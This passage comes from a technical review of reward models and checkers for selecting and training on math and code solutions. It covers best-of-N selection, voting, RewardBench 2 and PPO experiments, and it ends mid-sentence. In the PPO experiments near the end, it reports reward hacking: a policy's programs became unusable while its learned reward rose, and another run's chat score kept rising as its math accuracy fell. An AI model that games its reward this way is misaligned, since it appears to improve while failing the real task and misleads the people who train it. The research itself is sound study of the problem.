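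Weaker tests also seem to produce weaker reward models. Zhu and colleagues trained one version of CodeScaler on programs labelled by KodCode's tests and another on programs labelled by DeepCoder's. They then used each to train a policy on a third set of problems. The policy trained with the KodCode version solved 11.6% of problems from the contest site Codeforces, and the other solved 16.0%.

It is less clear whether a reward model should learn from partly correct programs. When Zhu and colleagues counted any program that passed more than 70% of its tests as correct, the trained policy's average score fell from 38.6% to 37.9%. The policy did worse on short Python exercises and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems, but better on CodeContests and Codeforces.

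A lot of code has no usable tests. Paul and colleagues point out that automatic testing works best on self-contained programs, while most real code depends on other files and libraries. Test writers also usually choose valid inputs, so a suite may not show how a program handles invalid ones. A reward model can score such code without running it, but the *Themis* results suggest that most reward models are weakest on this kind of code. They did substantially worse on bug fixes from GitHub projects than on contest programs.

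## Choosing one answer from 10,000 samples

Tests can separate working programs from broken ones, but math word problems don't come with tests. A developer who samples many solutions to a word problem needs another way to choose among them, and a chat reward model is an obvious candidate. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues measured how well this works with thousands of solutions.

### Coverage kept rising and selection did not

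Two of Meta's chatbots, the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each wrote 10,000 solutions to 256 problems. Half of the problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and half from MATH, which is harder. The researchers then compared three ways of choosing a final answer:

- majority voting;
- best-of-N with ArmoRM, which had a very high reasoning score on RewardBench;
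- a weighted vote, which adds up the ArmoRM scores of all the solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

To trace the effect of sample size, they drew 100 random subsets of each size and averaged the results.

All three methods beat a single sample and improved at first as the number of samples grew, then levelled off. Brown and colleagues variously put the start of this plateau before 100 samples, at around 100 and at several hundred. For the smaller Llama on MATH, increasing the samples from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 79.8% to 95.3%, but selection accuracy rose only from 38.7% to 39.8%.

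The extra samples supplied the first correct answer for about 20 of the 128 MATH problems, but selection got only one or two more right. With all 10,000 samples, the selector returned a wrong answer on about 71 problems that had a correct one among their samples. Sampling error on 128 problems is about four points, so the study can't reliably rank the three methods where their scores are close. That error is still far too small to explain the 55-point gap between how often a correct answer was available and how often it was selected. Brown and colleagues single out the reward model's performance as poor.

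### Whether there was anything for a grader to find

Coverage can overstate what a good grader could achieve, because it counts any solution whose final answer matches the key. A model that guesses a particular small whole number once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce it at least once in 10,000. Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and covered 57% with 10,000. Lucky guesses probably account for a good part of that 57%. If most rare correct answers were lucky, reading the solutions would not help a grader find them.

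The researchers therefore read 105 of the smaller Llama's GSM8K solutions whose final answers matched the key, three from each of 35 problems.

| Share of samples that match the key | Problems | Solutions read | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Faulty answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

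The reasoning was valid in 96 of the 105 solutions marked correct. Three of the other nine matched a wrong answer key for a problem about bets on horse races. The key multiplies $10 by 1.5 when it should multiply $11. This was the only GSM8K problem for which the larger Llama never produced the key's answer in 10,000 attempts.

Even on the problems the model rarely solved, 11 of the 12 solutions checked against a correct answer key were valid, so a better grader would have had valid solutions to choose from on GSM8K. The researchers did not repeat the check on MATH, where the problems are harder and the model may reach more of its correct answers by luck.

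### Why the top score often belongs to a wrong answer

The bell-curve model that predicted the RewardMATH scores also shows how a reward model with decent pairwise accuracy can choose badly from a large sample. If the scores of wrong solutions have a mean of 0, those of correct solutions have a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1, pairwise accuracy is Φ(1/√2), or about 76%. That is higher than ArmoRM's 67.5% on the RewardMATH pairs.

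Now take 100 solutions, 5 of them correct. The highest of the 95 wrong scores averages about 2.5, because 95 draws reach far into the upper end of the curve. The highest of 5 draws averages only about 1.2, and the shift brings the best correct score to about 2.2. More exactly, with m correct and w wrong solutions, the chance that a correct one ranks first is

P = ∫ m φ(x − 1) Φ(x − 1)^(m−1) Φ(x)^w dx.

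The first part of the integrand is the probability density of the best correct score at x, and Φ(x)^w is the probability that every wrong solution scores below x. For m = 5 and w = 95, P is about 0.33, so the reward model chooses a wrong solution about two times in three. The reward model still does much better than a random pick, which would be right 5% of the time.

With 60 correct solutions out of 100, the highest score averages about 2.2 among wrong solutions and 3.3 among correct ones. P, the probability that the top-scoring solution is correct, rises to 0.96, even though the reward model's pairwise accuracy is unchanged. Selection works well on problems the policy usually solves, where there is little to gain, and badly on those it rarely solves.

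This explains why selection falls short of coverage, but it doesn't explain why the curves go flat. Under these assumptions a correct solution is e^(x − 1/2) times as likely as a wrong one to score close to x, so the higher the top score, the more likely it is to be correct. Selection should therefore keep improving with more samples. A small change to the assumptions removes the improvement. If the wrong scores are spread 20% more widely, with a standard deviation of 1.2, pairwise accuracy falls only from 76% to 74%, but selection looks completely different:

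| Samples, 5% of them correct | Top score correct, equal spread | Top score correct, wrong scores spread more widely |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 13% |

Pairwise accuracy depends mostly on typical solutions, while selection from a large sample depends on the few with extreme scores.

Selection can also stop improving with more samples because a language model tends to repeat the same few approaches, and a reward model is likely to give near-copies similar scores. An approach that the language model takes 3% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing among 100 samples. Once the common approaches have all appeared, further samples mostly add copies, which don't change whether the best correct approach scores higher than the best wrong one.

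Both explanations fit the published curves. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues released the full sets of 10,000 samples from *Monkey Business*, so other researchers can score them with newer reward models and examine the extreme scores directly.

Some evidence suggests that newer reward models still have difficulty distinguishing correct solutions from very persuasive wrong ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, built a test set from GSM8K by pairing a random correct solution to each problem with the wrong solution that their reward model scored highest. The scores of correct and wrong solutions overlapped so much that they kept a pair only if the correct solution led by at least 2 points. They call the reward model poorly calibrated for mathematical correctness. It is probably Skywork-Reward-V2, which they name as the scorer in another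 experiment. We can't tell from the overlap how often best-of-N would fail, but best-of-N selects a correct solution only if it outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

### When voting fails too

Voting ignores the quality of the reasoning, so a persuasive error gets only one vote, like any other solution. If 60 of 100 solutions reach the correct answer, voting always returns it, whereas the reward model in the example fails 4% of the time. But more samples only make voting more likely to return the policy's most common answer. A correct answer that appears in 5% of samples still has a 5% share after 10,000, so the accuracy of voting has to level off.

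The same reward model can beat voting when the correct answer is a large minority. Suppose 35 of 100 solutions are correct, 40 share one wrong answer, and the other 25 are scattered. Voting picks the shared wrong answer, and larger samples with the same proportions make that outcome more likely. If the scores of correct and wrong solutions are equally spread, the reward model's top choice is correct 88% of the time.

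A weighted vote uses both the counts and the reward scores, but the counts usually dominate. If 40 samples give a wrong answer and 35 give the correct one, the correct solutions need an average score about 1.14 times as high as the wrong ones to overturn the majority. If only 5 samples are correct, their average must be eight times as high. The result also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores, because adding a constant to all of them moves the weighted vote closer to a plain count.

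*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) reports separate results for problems where correct solutions are a minority. Its grader is a small language model, not a chat reward model. It learns to reconstruct the reasoning from a problem and its answer, using solutions that a checker has marked right or wrong. The grader gives a solution a high score if its reasoning is likely given its final answer. Korman compared the grader with voting on 32 samples per problem, leaving out problems where the samples were all right or all wrong.

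| GSM8K problems | Trained grader | Majority voting | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions a minority (141) | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| Correct solutions a majority (331) | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |
| All (472) | 76.5% | 75.4% | 63.8% |

The grader gained about 27 problems in the first group and lost about 23 in the second, so the overall scores are nearly equal even though the two methods solve partly different sets of problems. A developer who could tell in advance which group a problem belonged to would do better using both methods, but that requires knowing whether the majority answer is right.

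On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to reach a target, Korman found a much larger difference. The grader chose correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for voting. A Countdown answer is an arithmetic expression, which reveals much more about the reasoning than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. That probably helps this grader, so the result may not hold for other graders.

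### Problems with several right answers

Voting has another weakness on problems that accept more than one answer. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, study questions about cause and effect, such as which variables a researcher should control for when estimating the effect of a treatment. Several sets of variables may be equally valid. Suppose 60% of samples are valid but divide evenly among four different answers, while the other 40% share one wrong answer. Each valid answer gets 15% of the vote and the wrong one wins. In general, if a share ρ of the samples is valid and divides evenly among M answers, a single wrong answer with the remaining share wins whenever

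M > ρ / (1 − ρ).

In one set of 576 groups of eight sampled solutions, each group with at least one valid answer, a wrong answer won the vote outright in 39% of the groups.

The researchers wrote a symbolic checker that uses the diagram of causes and effects supplied with a question to test whether a proposed answer meets the formal criteria. It needs no reference answer. They used it to select one of eight solutions per question and compared it with several other selectors, including the 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, on the same samples.

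| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Symbolic checker | 42.1% |
| Majority voting | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (general) | 30.5% |
| LLM judge | 27.3% |

The benchmark grades answers with the same test that the checker applies, which partly explains the checker's 11.6-point lead over the reward model. Comparing the reward model with voting is more informative. Voting is at a particular disadvantage here because votes are split among different valid answers, a problem that a reward model avoids by scoring each solution separately. Even so, one of the strongest chat reward models of 2025 did no better than voting.

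Vaidya and colleagues trained a process reward model to imitate the checker's scores. On a related set of questions, this model selected answers no better than voting did, and it did not improve with more samples. The checker itself did better as samples were added. With one of the policies, its accuracy rose from 20.6% with one sample to 57.9% with 32, while voting reached only 32.5%.

These questions are about causal reasoning, so they are indirect evidence about mathematics and code. But many mathematical problems also have several valid answers, such as those that ask for a counterexample or for any number with a given property, and votes would split among those answers in the same way.

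### Reading the candidates side by side

A scalar reward model scores each solution separately. In generative selection, a language model instead reads a numbered list of candidates, reasons about them and picks the best one. If two solutions disagree at a step, the model can focus on that step.

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose one solution from several. They collected mathematics and code problems that the same language model solved less than half the time, and put 2 to 16 of that model's solutions in each mathematics prompt and up to 16 in each code prompt. At least one solution and at most half were correct, so the selector could not succeed just by following the majority. A checker had already marked every solution, and reinforcement learning rewarded the selector for choosing a correct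 one. The next table shows the results with eight candidates per problem. AIME and HMMT are mathematics contests.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Majority voting | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | not applicable |
| 1.7B selector, prompted only | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B selector, trained | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.8% |
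| 8B selector, prompted only | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Coverage | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

*The trained selector is the one trained on mathematics in the first three columns and the one trained on code in the last.*

Without training, the small model was barely better than a random choice. In mathematics, training brought it close to a prompted model nearly five times its size. The trained model's lead over voting was small on both AIME contests, which have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. But on HMMT, the trained model gained 11 points over a random choice, while voting gained nothing. When it chose among solutions by a stronger 8B model, it scored 56.3% on HMMT, almost equal to the coverage of 56.7%.

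The comparison includes no reward model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reading the candidate answers together. Training on checked answers may matter just as much, as it did for AceMath's scalar reward models, which also beat voting.

### When no candidate is correct

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 solutions to each of 150 recent contest problems from three open reasoning models. The majority answer was correct 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample had the correct answer 87.7% of the time, so a perfect selector would have gained about nine points. For the smaller Llama with 100 samples, the gap was about 41 points. The two gaps come from different problems and sample sizes, but they suggest that selection limits recent reasoning models much less than it limited the smaller Llama.

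When voting was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases. No reward model could have corrected the other 57%, however well it judged correctness, because it can only choose from what the policy has written. Ma and Zhang therefore tested ways to produce new answers. In the most reliable one, the model wrote eight programs to compute the answer. If at least six produced the same answer when run, it replaced the one chosen by voting. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and replaced no correct answers with wrong ones. Lowering the threshold to five programs corrected 2.8 per 100 but replaced 0.7 correct answers with wrong ones.

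Sampling eight more written solutions from the same model and applying the same rule changed very few answers. The model usually repeated its original answer, or its new solutions did not agree on a different one. Programs can also run without errors and compute the wrong thing. The experiment does not show that running the code caused the improvement, because writing a program may also lead the model to a different approach.

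### Code can turn coverage into solved problems

For programs, Brown and colleagues ran the tests and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed, so they needed neither votes nor a reward model. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per task and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system, which used stronger models, solved 43%.

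Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than a single attempt by a more expensive model. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeated attempts also work for formal proofs, with a checker such as Lean.

These figures apply only if the tests exist when the developer has to choose. The experiment used the same tests to pick the winning attempt and to grade it. A developer with a newly reported bug often has no test for it yet. Flawed tests can also reject correct programs, and Brown and colleagues found flawed tests in both of their coding benchmarks.

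Without tests, choosing a program is harder in one respect than choosing a mathematical answer. Two correct programs seldom match word for word, so there is usually no most common answer to choose by voting. One can group programs by their outputs on the same inputs and pick one from the largest group, but this requires running them and finding inputs on which their outputs differ. On most inputs, the faulty prime function would be grouped with the correct one.

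The remaining option is a grader that reads the code, but the selectors trained by Toshniwal and colleagues struggled to choose between programs. On LiveCodeBench, the selector trained on code achieved 28% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 80% on AIME 2024 for the one trained on mathematics. When the candidates came from the stronger 8B model, the code selector's choices were correct 56.5% of the time, against 55.8% for a random choice and 67.0% for a perfect one. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this partly to training labels that come from imperfect tests. They also argue that comparing programs requires considering more things at once, including unusual inputs and running time.

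## RewardBench 2 and 113 reward models used for selection and training

Most selection experiments have compared only a handful of reward models, and few have also used those models in training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor to RewardBench, used 113 reward models to choose among sampled responses, and trained policies against 17 reward models.

### Mathematics questions from real users

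The mathematics part of RewardBench 2 uses 183 previously unpublished questions that people had typed to a chatbot. They range from school geometry and physics to university calculus, combinatorics and chemistry. One question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response is that it is acute and scalene. All three wrong responses call it obtuse, two of them claiming that 80° is more than 90°.

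Eight language models, three of them mathematics specialists, each wrote five responses to every question. The most common answer served as a provisional answer key, and a small language model sorted the responses by whether they matched it. Malik and colleagues then checked every item by hand, because automatic matching often failed on rounding, units and long answers. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the one correct response above all three wrong ones, so random guessing would get 25% of items right.

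| Grader | Kind | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 85.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, experimental version | reward model | 83.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | reward model | 77.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | reward model | 77.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 75.0% |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | reward model | 69.9% |
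| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | reward model | 62.8% |

Most other leading reward models scored between 60% and 74%. With 183 items, the sampling error on a single score is about three points.

The shared-score formula from the RewardMATH comparison, with three wrong responses instead of nine, converts these figures to pairwise accuracies. The standard Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 has an implied accuracy of about 90%, close to its 89% on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs. Its 2024 predecessor has an implied accuracy of 81%, well above its 65.9% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs when the responses matched in style.

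The difference could be due to easier questions or to which models wrote the responses. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each RM-Bench pair, but in RewardBench 2 a strong model may have written the correct response and weaker models the wrong ones. A reward model could then raise its score by recognising the stronger model's writing. Malik and colleagues examined this for their factuality questions and found no clear difference in difficulty between items with responses from one model and items with responses from several, but this may not hold for mathematics.

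Newer results are hard to compare with these. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each item into three pairs, which raises the guessing rate to 50%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 of the mathematics items to develop its evaluation method, leaving 83 for testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's results database, *Reward Modeling*, covers 188 graders and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

### Where the ability comes from

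Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the preference data and the training settings. The two preference datasets were the Tülu 3 collection of 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and the 2024 Skywork collection. The next table shows mathematics scores for the run with the best overall average in each combination.

| Starting model | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
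|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before preference training | 62.3% | 60.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9% | 66.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before preference training | 65.6% | not given | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not given | not given | 69.9% |

Malik and colleagues conclude that the starting model matters overwhelmingly for mathematics, while the choice of data shows no clear trend. With both datasets, the Qwen reward model got about 18 more items right than the Llama model of similar size. It got only three more right than the 70B Llama model, which is ten times its size, so it is safer to treat those two as equal.

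The apparent exception in the Tülu column, where Qwen's lead is tiny, is due to the length of training. The Qwen reward model scored 70.5% on mathematics after one pass over the Tülu data, 64.5% after two and 61.2% after three. The table shows the two-pass run because its average over all subjects was slightly higher. Malik and colleagues published five such series, and further passes did not raise the mathematics score in any of them, even where the overall average improved.

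This is good evidence that the network could mostly recognise correct solutions before preference training, which taught it to express that ability as a score but weakened the ability if continued. The ability appears to come largely from pretraining. A reward model built on the base Qwen 2.5 7B, before any instruction tuning, scored 68.3%, and one built on the base Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.2%.

The small models in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series, all trained on the same pairs, show the same effect. The model built on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored 71.6% on these questions, higher than the models built on Llama 3.2 with one billion (59.6%) and three billion (69.4%).

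But preference data can add a lot. At eight billion parameters, the Llama version matched the Qwen3 one, and its 77.6% is at least 11 points above every score in the Llama 3.1 8B row of the table. The same starting model did much better with far more data and more carefully checked labels. The experimental version, which added discarded pairs with their labels reversed, gained another five points. So the finding that data hardly matters holds for two ordinary preference collections with mostly machine-made labels, but it may not hold for labels that someone has checked.

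Bias towards related models may also confound the mathematics scores. On 977 chat prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly but significantly favour text from the family of language models they were built on. Three of the eight models that wrote the mathematics responses were Qwen models, two of them mathematics specialists. If their solutions were correct more often than average, a Qwen reward model would gain a few points from this bias alone. Still, the advantage could reflect real skill, since Qwen 2.5 is known to be strong at mathematics and better problem solvers were also better judges on RewardMATH.

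### Choosing from 16 responses

For the selection experiment, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tülu 3 8B, again using the version without preference training. The prompts came from seven tests, including GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+, which covers short Python programs. The researchers chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got too many of the 16 responses right, which left the reward models little to distinguish.

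Across the 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score and the average selection result had a correlation of 0.87. The mathematics score was an especially good predictor of results on GSM8K, MATH and the coding benchmark HumanEval+, although RewardBench 2 has no code section. This may be because reward models built on stronger language models judge both subjects better.

A correlation of this kind depends on how varied the reward models are. Malik and colleagues published individual results for the 17 reward models that they also used in training. Three of these had learned from deliberately flipped labels, and excluding them lowers the correlation from about 0.92 to 0.66. The benchmark is therefore very good at identifying bad reward models but only moderately good at ranking decent ones.

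The published selection results are averages over all seven tests, with no figures for a single random response or for a perfect selector, so they can't show how much of the available improvement in mathematics or code the reward models delivered. Preference Proxy Evaluations, an older benchmark built by Frick and colleagues in 2024, gives a better idea of this.

### Agreement with voters and agreement with the checker

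Frick and colleagues separately measured how often a reward model agreed with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena and how often it preferred a correct response to an incorrect one. To measure the second, they used MATH for mathematics and MBPP-Plus for short Python programs. They also included a baseline that always prefers the longer response.

| Reward model | Mathematics: votes | Mathematics: correct pairs | Mathematics: best selection | Code: votes | Code: correct pairs | Code: best selection |
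|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 68.6% | 79% | 60.7% | 66.9% | 68% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 61.5% | 73% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 44% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 70% | 50.0% | 61.0% | 52% | 58.1% |
| ArmoRM | 59.3% | 71% | 50.8% | 61.0% | 54% | 60.2% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.0% | 68% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 74% | 81.9% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 61.6% | 65% | 49.9% | 57.9% | 49% | 56.7% |
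| Longer response wins | 57.5% | 50% | 34.9% | 61.4% | 31% | 56.8% |

The "best selection" columns appear to give the highest accuracy that each model's choices reached at any sample size up to 32. A sample of one is a random response, so no score in these columns can be lower than the accuracy of random choice. Random choice was therefore right at most 34.9% of the time in mathematics and at most 55.9% in code, the lowest code score among all the models tested. A perfect selector would have reached 100% with all 32 samples, because Frick and colleagues dropped every problem that had no correct response.

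In mathematics, every real reward model in the table gained at least 13 points over a random response, and Athene-RM-70B gained at least 26, or about 40% of the possible improvement. In code, several gained almost nothing. InternLM2-7B, Nemotron and the length rule all peaked between 56% and 57%, which is probably what they scored with one sample.

The length rule shows most clearly that a method can predict votes without recognising correct code. It agreed with 61.4% of the votes on code, more than ArmoRM or Skywork-Reward did, but preferred the correct program in only 31% of pairs. OffsetBias, which was trained on data designed to remove common biases, was the best of the reward models at recognising working programs but among the worst at predicting votes on code.

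Frick and colleagues later trained policies with nine of these reward models. Across those nine, agreement with votes correlates with accuracy on correct pairs at about 0.84 in mathematics and 0.18 in code. Without the best and worst models, the mathematics figure falls to about 0.13. Some of the disagreement could come from the prompts, which differ between the votes and the checked problems. Even so, a developer who picked a code reward model by its agreement with voters would have learned very little about whether it could recognise a working program.

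LLM judges were also weak at judging code. With the more elaborate of two set-ups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct solution in 86% of mathematics pairs but the correct program in only 54% of code pairs.

Newer reward models have improved on both measures. The 2024 version of Skywork-Reward agreed with 62.2% of votes and was right on 62.5% of correctness pairs, averaged over five subjects. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 77.3% and 83.4%, respectively. A reward model can therefore agree more with voters without becoming less accurate, at least on average across subjects.

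### Seventeen training runs

Malik and colleagues then trained Tülu 3 8B against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm, and measured the results on nine tests. The model scored 54.1% before this training, and a version trained directly on the Tülu preference pairs, without a reward model, scored 60.3%.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
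|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, with Tülu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.7% | 48.0–53.8% | 59.5–60.7% |
| Built on Tülu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7% | 49.2–50.0% | 57.0–58.5% |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9% | 54.7–56.4% | 54.5–56.4% |
| Built on Tülu, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0% | 20.8–49.8% | 38.0–56.4% |

*The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so their levels are not comparable.*

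In the first row, reward models nearly 19 points apart on the benchmark produced policies with no visible difference in results. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6%. Five of the nine reward models appear, from their training settings, to have mathematics scores between 51.9% and 62.3%, and these scores didn't predict the policies' results either.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best at selection but nearly the worst in training, even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B come from the same base model. The one with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Even the most successful of the three in training did no better than a reward model trained on flipped labels. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt performance, though less. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues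 loosened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

*RewardBench 2* did not establish why a shared origin matters so much. One possible reason is that training also depends on the size of the scores, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* showed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy is too coarse a measure because it treats every error as harmful, even though errors affect training in different ways.

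Reward models from the policy's own family didn't reliably produce better policies in one set of experiments. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label pairs of responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained a copy of it on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and had Arena visitors vote on the resulting policies. InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, produced the third-best policy. Skywork-Reward, built on Llama 3.1 8B, left its policy no more popular than the untrained model, as did three other reward models. Origin may have mattered less here because DPO uses the reward model only to choose which responses to pair, so the size of its scores doesn't matter.

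Like the selection results, the PPO results are averages, so they can't separate progress in mathematics or code from progress in following instructions. They also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so if a policy improved and then began to exploit its reward model, the table would show only the improvement. Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

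## Meta's training experiments with learned rewards and added correctness checks

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at Meta and tested its mathematics and code separately every ten training steps, whereas only averages were reported for the 17 PPO runs. Training on a learned reward slightly improved the model's mathematics, but by the end the model failed nearly every programming problem that came without worked examples. This did not happen when the researchers checked answers and ran programs during training.

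### What earlier training runs found

OpenAI had reported losses from RLHF two years earlier in its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). PPO lowered scores on several public language tests, a loss OpenAI called an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates recovered most of the loss, but the model still trailed GPT-3 at translation and on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model never fully restored the scores. This evidence is only indirect, because none of the tests specifically covered mathematics or code.

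Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used Tülu 2 13B as the policy and trained their main reward models on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs labelled with GPT-4's preferences on a wide range of prompts.

| Training | GSM8K | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| PPO, 13B reward model | 53.0% | 47.7% |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 58.0% | 47.3% |
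| PPO, 70B reward model, extra mathematics and code prompts | 56.5% | 48.4% |

*The coding column counts a problem as solved if any of ten programs passes.*

A general reward model helped considerably with school mathematics, and a larger one helped more. The best policy reached 62% on GSM8K when the prompts came from that benchmark's training set. The gains in coding were small at every size. Adding more preference data, some of it mathematical, raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0% to 79.8%, but the policy trained with it scored 51.0% on GSM8K, down from 53.0%.

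Using the same reward models to choose among 16 responses raised GSM8K accuracy to 60.5% and 67.0%, about twice the gain from training.

Ivison and colleagues also continued one run for three passes through the prompts. GSM8K accuracy peaked after the first pass and then fell, while the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by GPT-4, kept rising. Weakening the drift penalty had a similar effect. A developer who watched only the chat score would have seen no reason to stop training. The reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences, so a GPT-4 judge was likely to favor whatever they rewarded.

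### Which reward model scored which prompts

Xu and colleagues trained on five tasks at once and built three reward models to score them.

| Task | Reward model | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| General chat; instruction following; mathematics and code | Helpfulness (70B) | chat, instruction-following and reasoning preferences |
| Engagement | Engagement (70B) | predictions of whether users would like a response |
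| Harmful requests | Safety (8B) | human safety preferences |

The helpfulness model was trained partly on reasoning data, so it isn't a pure chat reward model. If the team used every listed dataset in full, the training data contained about 800,000 pairs. Roughly a sixth came from two reasoning collections, UltraInteract and Argilla Math, and most of the rest came from general chat data and a larger version of UltraFeedback. The team trained one model for chat, instructions and reasoning because they had seen performance on these tasks rise together.

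They also published examples of its mistakes. One problem asks for 9 × 12/7 × (−35/36), which is −15. A solution that drops the minus sign and answers 15 scored 4.75, while a correct solution scored 4.59. In a task about recognising perfect cubes, a program consisting of a long list of numbers, many of them not cubes, scored 1.8. A short program that the researchers labelled "high" quality scored 0.96. That program is also wrong, because it uses Python's integer square root where it needs a cube root, so it rejects 27.

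### Better mathematics and unusable programs

All the main runs began from a "warm-up" model, trained with supervised training and then 3,000 steps of DPO. The DPO baseline continued to 14,000 steps. The PPO baseline ran for 600 steps with batches of 1,024 and used a single reward model, trained on all the preference data, for every prompt. The last column shows the version of Meta's method that did best on these subjects.

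| Test | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | Meta's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 44% | 45% | 46% | 48% |
| GSM8K | 88% | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| MBPP, no examples | 51% | 49% | 0.2% | 63% |
| MBPP, four examples | 57% | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15% | 59% | 0.6% | 76% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 70% | 66% | 71% |

PPO improved both mathematics scores without any checker. But on HumanEval without examples, the trained policy solved one of 164 problems. Scores on both coding tests fell sharply as training went on, which Xu and colleagues call severe reward hacking.

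The same policy's results with four worked examples in the prompt suggest a narrower problem. It did better than the warm-up model on MBPP and only slightly worse on HumanEval, by about seven problems. It could still write working programs, so without examples it had probably stopped presenting them in a form that the test software could extract and run. The warm-up model's HumanEval scores, 15% without examples and 70% with them, show how much presentation can matter. The paper includes no failed programs from the end of the PPO run, so this explanation is an inference.

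The collapse is only weak evidence that the learned reward destroyed the policy's programming skill. It would still be reward hacking if the reward rose while the programs became unusable, and the policy's hidden ability is of little use to someone whose code doesn't run.

### Judges that can overrule the score

Meta's remedy, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization, adds what the researchers call judges. The judges for mathematics and code are ordinary checkers. Each training step works as follows:

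1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch from one task.
2. The judges for that task examine every response. In mathematics, a script compares the final answer with a reference. In coding, a script extracts the program and runs it on stored unit tests. Other scripts test instructions such as "answer in two paragraphs", and language models look for factual errors, unsafe content and needless refusals.
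3. A response that fails any judge counts as a violation.
4. The reward model scores each response and a baseline response to the same prompt, such as the preferred response in its training data.
5. An algorithm updates the policy using both the scores and the verdicts.

In the most successful version for mathematics and code, the reward for a response is

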